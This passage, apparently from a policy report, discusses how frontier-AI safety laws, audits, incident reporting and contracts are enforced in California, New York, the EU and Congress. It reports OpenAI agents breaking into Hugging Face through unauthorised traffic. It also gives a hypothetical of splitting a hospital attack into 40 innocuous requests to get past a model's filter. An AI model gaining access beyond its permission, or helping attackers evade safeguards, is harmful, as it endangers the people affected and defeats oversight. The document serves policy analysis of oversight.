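These triggers have different weaknesses, so a law could use one to catch models that another misses. Spending could determine which companies must keep records and test everything they build, including models they never release. Other developers could be required to run a basic set of tests on models above a low compute threshold. If any competent tester found that a model scored high on a dangerous task, the strict rules could apply to it whatever it had cost. CAISI, for instance, measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability without needing to know how much compute Z.ai had used.

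Such a law would still miss a dangerous model from a small company until somebody tested it, and if the weights were already public, the test would come too late to stop the release. It would also be more complicated than a law based on a single number, and companies would dispute every test that went against them. But it would be much harder to avoid than a compute threshold alone, which a company could stay under by training a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The company would also have to keep its spending low and keep outsiders from finding out what its model could do.

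## Who would check compliance and punish breaches

A company can break a safety law without penalty unless someone notices and has the power to act. A few state officials are responsible for enforcing such laws on frontier models in the United States, and the European Commission is responsible in the European Union.

### The laws so far

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. The EU's duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until August 2026.

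| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish reports on new models; report critical incidents | Much the same | Test models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft, report serious incidents |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
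| Enforcer | The attorney general; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services supervises | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission has the widest powers. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. California's law provides for fines but gives nobody the power to take a model off the market.

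California lets each company write its own safety framework, then fines large developers that don't follow theirs. AEI considers mandatory disclosure the right place to start because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. That is reasonable, but a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less in its framework.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model with high hacking ability without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Because OpenAI had written the framework, it was interpreting its own text. If a regulator had written it, the regulator could have said what the wording meant.

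No fine or government lawsuit under the Californian or European provisions appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because the laws are new and investigators often work for months before announcing anything.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

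1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

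Large companies control their finances in much the same way. An American executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison, but the accord states no penalty. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint somebody to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

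Outsiders can still question companies about the steps in the accord. A journalist can ask Meta who its auditor is, and an investor can ask which directors sit on the committee. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor might also face a deception case under consumer law, though one that openly dropped its auditor probably would not. The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of them.

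### Two bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models yet. The best-known proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with Democratic support. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed to add containment language to the bill after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

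On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, published a section-by-section summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service carried her announcement). The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival federal bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy says the bill would also have outsiders check the companies' work. Neither proposal had final legislative text, so the exact powers they would grant could still change.

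Enforcement powers vary in strength. A fine punishes a company for what it has already done. A corrective order requires it to repair a fault, such as a filter that attackers can get past, by a certain date while customers keep using the model. An emergency power lets officials shut the model down at once. Officials would need corrective orders most often, because most faults are worth repairing but few justify shutting down a product that hospitals and banks depend on.

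An emergency power is easier to abuse, so the law has to specify what evidence officials need to issue an order, how long the order lasts and how quickly a court will review it. But without such a law, officials may improvise, as the Commerce Department did in June when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The sponsors disagree most about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July bill was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid differing state rules. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could set stricter rules.

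A patchwork of state laws is a serious problem when the laws conflict, but a smaller one when some are merely stricter than others. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. Different definitions and forms still cost money, but companies with over $500 million in revenue can afford lawyers to deal with them. The risk of replacing state laws with a federal one is that Congress then fails to update it. AI changes quickly enough for this to matter, since GPT-4 was less than three months old three years before the June draft.

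In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 19 other organisations asked the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They wanted the government to require independent audits and set binding safety standards, rather than let companies write their own. Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies were among the signers, so support was not limited to groups that work on AI.

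### How an audit works

Nearly all these schemes rely on outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with access to non-public information. The auditor also compares the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Kestrel is the invented model whose developer had to show that it would not help attackers. An auditor examining it would start with a specific claim, such as that a filter checks every request. The auditor would ask for the filter's design, records and test results, interview the engineers, and try to get past the filter. The developer could correct factual errors in the draft report but should not be able to change its conclusions. The published report would state what the auditor examined and how much confidence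 readers should have in the result.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At level 1, the best of current practice, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

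Deception is a realistic worry. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during those tests. Kestrel's developer could show the auditor a strict filter and run a looser, cheaper one for customers. An auditor at level 1 might not notice the switch. To catch it, the auditor would have to check, without warning and perhaps continuously, which software the company's servers were running.

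Audit findings also go out of date. A finding about Kestrel's filter may be wrong a week later if the developer changes the filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire when any of them stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews, automatic monitoring, and new reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

The paper's 48 authors include Casper, Weil, Ball, Bengio and Bommasani, who disagree about much else. They do not necessarily endorse every claim in it, and some work for evaluators that would gain business if audits became compulsory. Still, support for outside checks is broader than support for licences or bans.

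### Who appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it, as did the agencies that rated banks' securities before 2008. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can bar them from auditing public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with standards that the government approves.

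The best evidence that payment influences auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

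The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than judgments of whether a model is safe. But the experiment strongly supports letting someone other than the developer appoint the auditor, and paying for audits through a levy.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it has audited. They propose standard terms so that a company can't choose whichever auditor asks for the least. Without these terms, an honest auditor can lose work to a lenient one even if neither takes a bribe.

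### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's work at Anthropic is an example of auditing with deep access but limited rights to publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gave a METR team access much like an employee's, and agreed that METR would publish its risk assessments.

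METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from August to October. It held about fifteen interviews and examined private data on training, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

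In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. Faster development leaves less time to check compliance. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

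The evidence that remained is ambiguous. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could argue that very little had changed. METR's researchers had seen more evidence but can't show it to sceptics. Much of this hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

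Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly about safety. An audit that let a competitor copy its training methods would speed up the race that worries both organisations. But Anthropic also profits from secrecy, and it decided what to remove.

The arrangement still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version that METR read was less certain and said the company might plausibly exceed that factor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already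 have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that could veto the whole review might have kept that disagreement private.

A company's formal right to redact doesn't predict how much it will remove. For an October review of another part of the same risk report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything, and it removed nothing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they had worked only from the company's internal report. They therefore had much less secret material to reveal. Deeper access lets auditors find out more but probably reduces the share of their findings that they can publish.

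One remedy is to give the full report to someone with a duty to read it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Congress should see METR's full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion of a subpoena. A permanent authority with secure offices would be better placed to read such reports than a committee that must demand documents one at a time, and it could also decide which redactions to allow.

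Depending on a company for access can compromise an evaluator. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it can't do this work unless Anthropic gives it access. So far, this hasn't stopped METR from criticising the company. In May, METR (2026) published its view that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. With a legal right of access, the public would no longer have to rely on evaluators to risk their access by criticising a company, or on the company to tolerate it.

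### What counts as an incident

Auditors visit only occasionally, so authorities also depend on companies to report what goes wrong between visits. The law has to define which events they must report. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that before releasing a model, its developer would argue for the release in a "national security case", a safety case about threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. After release, any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident.

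The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, within 24 hours at most. The agency could help contain the danger, then investigate with extensive access to the model and the company's documents. If it found a fault that other developers shared, it could order all of them to fix it. Ortega based these powers on those used in aviation, nuclear energy and research on dangerous germs, where authorities also collect reports of near misses.

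The EU defines a serious incident by its consequences. Something must go wrong with an AI system and lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition was written with finished products such as medical devices in mind, and it fits general-purpose models badly. A model's developer may never learn that another company's product built on the model has hurt someone. The word "indirectly" could cover almost any death in which a chatbot played some part, and "irreversible" could exclude a week-long power cut. The voluntary code for model developers adds serious breaches of a model's security, such as theft of its weights, but still focuses mostly on harm.

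Suppose that two months after Kestrel's release, a criminal divides an attack on a hospital into 40 innocent-looking requests. Kestrel's filter lets them all through. The hospital's security software blocks the attack at the last step, and nobody is hurt. A week later, an engineer at Kestrel's developer finds the requests in the company's records.

This is clearly an incident under Ortega's scheme, because the developer had claimed the filter would stop requests for help with attacks. The company reports it within 24 hours. The agency warns other hospitals, examines the records and tests whether the same trick works on other companies' models. It works on two of them, so the agency orders all three developers to make their filters check series of requests as well as single ones.

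Under the EU's definition, the company probably has nothing to report, because nobody died, the hospital stayed open and the weights are safe. It isn't clear that Kestrel malfunctioned, since it did what its user asked. The criminal can try the same method on another model, whose developer has heard nothing about it. If the next attack closes an emergency department for a weekend, lawyers could dispute whether the disruption was irreversible. If a patient dies in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital, the incident is clearly serious, but the report would come only after the death.

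California officials would probably not hear about the near miss either. The state's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

Ortega's definition has the opposite weakness. Suppose people make 200,000 attempts a month to get past Kestrel's filter, and one in 10,000 succeeds. If the developer claims in its case that the filter stops such requests, each of the 20 successes weakens the case, and the agency gets 20 reports a month about one model. If the developer claims only that the filter stops 99.9% of attempts, none of the successes needs a report, because the filter is doing better than that. Numerical claims would keep the number of reports manageable. But a developer could also avoid reporting by claiming very little, for instance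 that the filter stops "many" attempts. Somebody would have to reject weak claims before release, which would make the scheme similar to an approval system.

Even a short deadline starts only when the company understands what has happened. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A 24-hour deadline from discovery would have changed little in those two months. A duty to investigate unexplained traffic within a set time might have helped more.

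### Few inspectors and small fines

METR's assessment gives a rough idea of the staff an authority would need. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to examine one question at one company. Examining four such questions at each of six companies would take about 660 person-weeks, or 14 people working for a year. Repeating the work every quarter would take nearly 60 people. A government can easily afford that many salaries, even high ones.

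Qualified staff for an authority would be hard to find. They need to understand how models are trained, how tests fail and how computer networks are attacked, and most people with this knowledge work for the companies or the evaluators. Rules that make them wait before moving between these employers and the authority protect independence but leave fewer candidates. Brundage and colleagues would let private auditors do much of the checking, partly so that governments need less expertise of their own. An authority would still need enough experts to judge the quality of the audits.

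The size of the fines is a simpler problem. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue promises a month of testing in its safety framework, then skips it to gain $300 million in sales. If it has a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine must be at least $600 million to cancel the expected gain. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual revenue, or $600 million here, which might just be enough if the Commission imposed all of it.

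A company caught breaking the rules may lose customers as well as face fines, and a state lawsuit would make embarrassing documents public. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which raises the chance of detection at little cost. These pressures work best on a company that sells to cautious customers such as banks. American legislators could base fines on revenue, as the EU does, without adding safety duties.

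### Models that never leave the company

An authority that checks models only after their public release may miss the most capable ones. At least one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Mowshowitz observes that a sceptic looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic's progress had mostly kept to its old pace. The company's internal models make that argument hard to defend.

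Existing laws cover internal use unevenly. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The EU's duties apply mainly to models that developers put on the European market. Ortega's scheme covers only publicly released models, though he notes that developers could also write national security cases for internal ones. If his scheme had been law in July, it might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

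Brundage and colleagues would solve this by auditing the company as a whole, including how it uses its own models and who makes its safety decisions. ARI and its allies also want examinations before a company deploys a model internally. These audits would expose a company's most valuable secrets to the auditors, including models its competitors don't know exist. Judging by METR's experience, the public would probably get only heavily redacted reports on such models.

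Checking also has to keep up with internal development. METR's review of Anthropic's models from 15 July came out 113 days later, on 5 November, and by then Anthropic had newer ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each company publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If checking takes longer, either the company must slow down or people must accept that it is using systems nobody has finished examining.

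### Contracts until there are statutes

Rosenbacke and three colleagues do not want to wait for legislators. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time. Independent evaluators can examine models and warn of problems, but they can't stop anything. The researchers propose to fix this in three steps. First, a company would publish who can stop a model, when that person got this power, how many decisions changed after a challenge, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the stop. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop a model. Eventually, a law would make the arrangement permanent.

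The first step takes little effort, and some companies could already give a respectable answer. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House accord. But if a company controls the halt, it can lift it when a competitor gets ahead, which is why the contract matters.

A contract could go further than the accord because a court can enforce it. Kestrel's developer could agree not to release a model until an evaluator approved it, and the evaluator could ask a judge to block a release that broke the agreement. Contracts are also quick to write, and they can cover internal models that no statute mentions. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began by agreement among banks and later became law.

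The weakness of enforcing rules by contract is that both sides can usually agree to change the contract, and the public is not a party to it. A small evaluator that depends on a company for access may not want to sue it. The company could promise to forfeit a large deposit if it ignored a veto, but American courts often refuse to enforce terms whose only purpose is to punish. A company that thinks safety rules are foolish would not sign.

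Buyers have more bargaining power than evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits a condition of public contracts, with the strictest terms in fields such as health and defence, and to require frontier companies that sell to them to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. A developer that refused an audit would lose sales, and the buyer could stop paying without having to prove harm in court. This would work well for companies that want government business, but it would not reach a developer that gives its weights away or keeps its best model for its own research.
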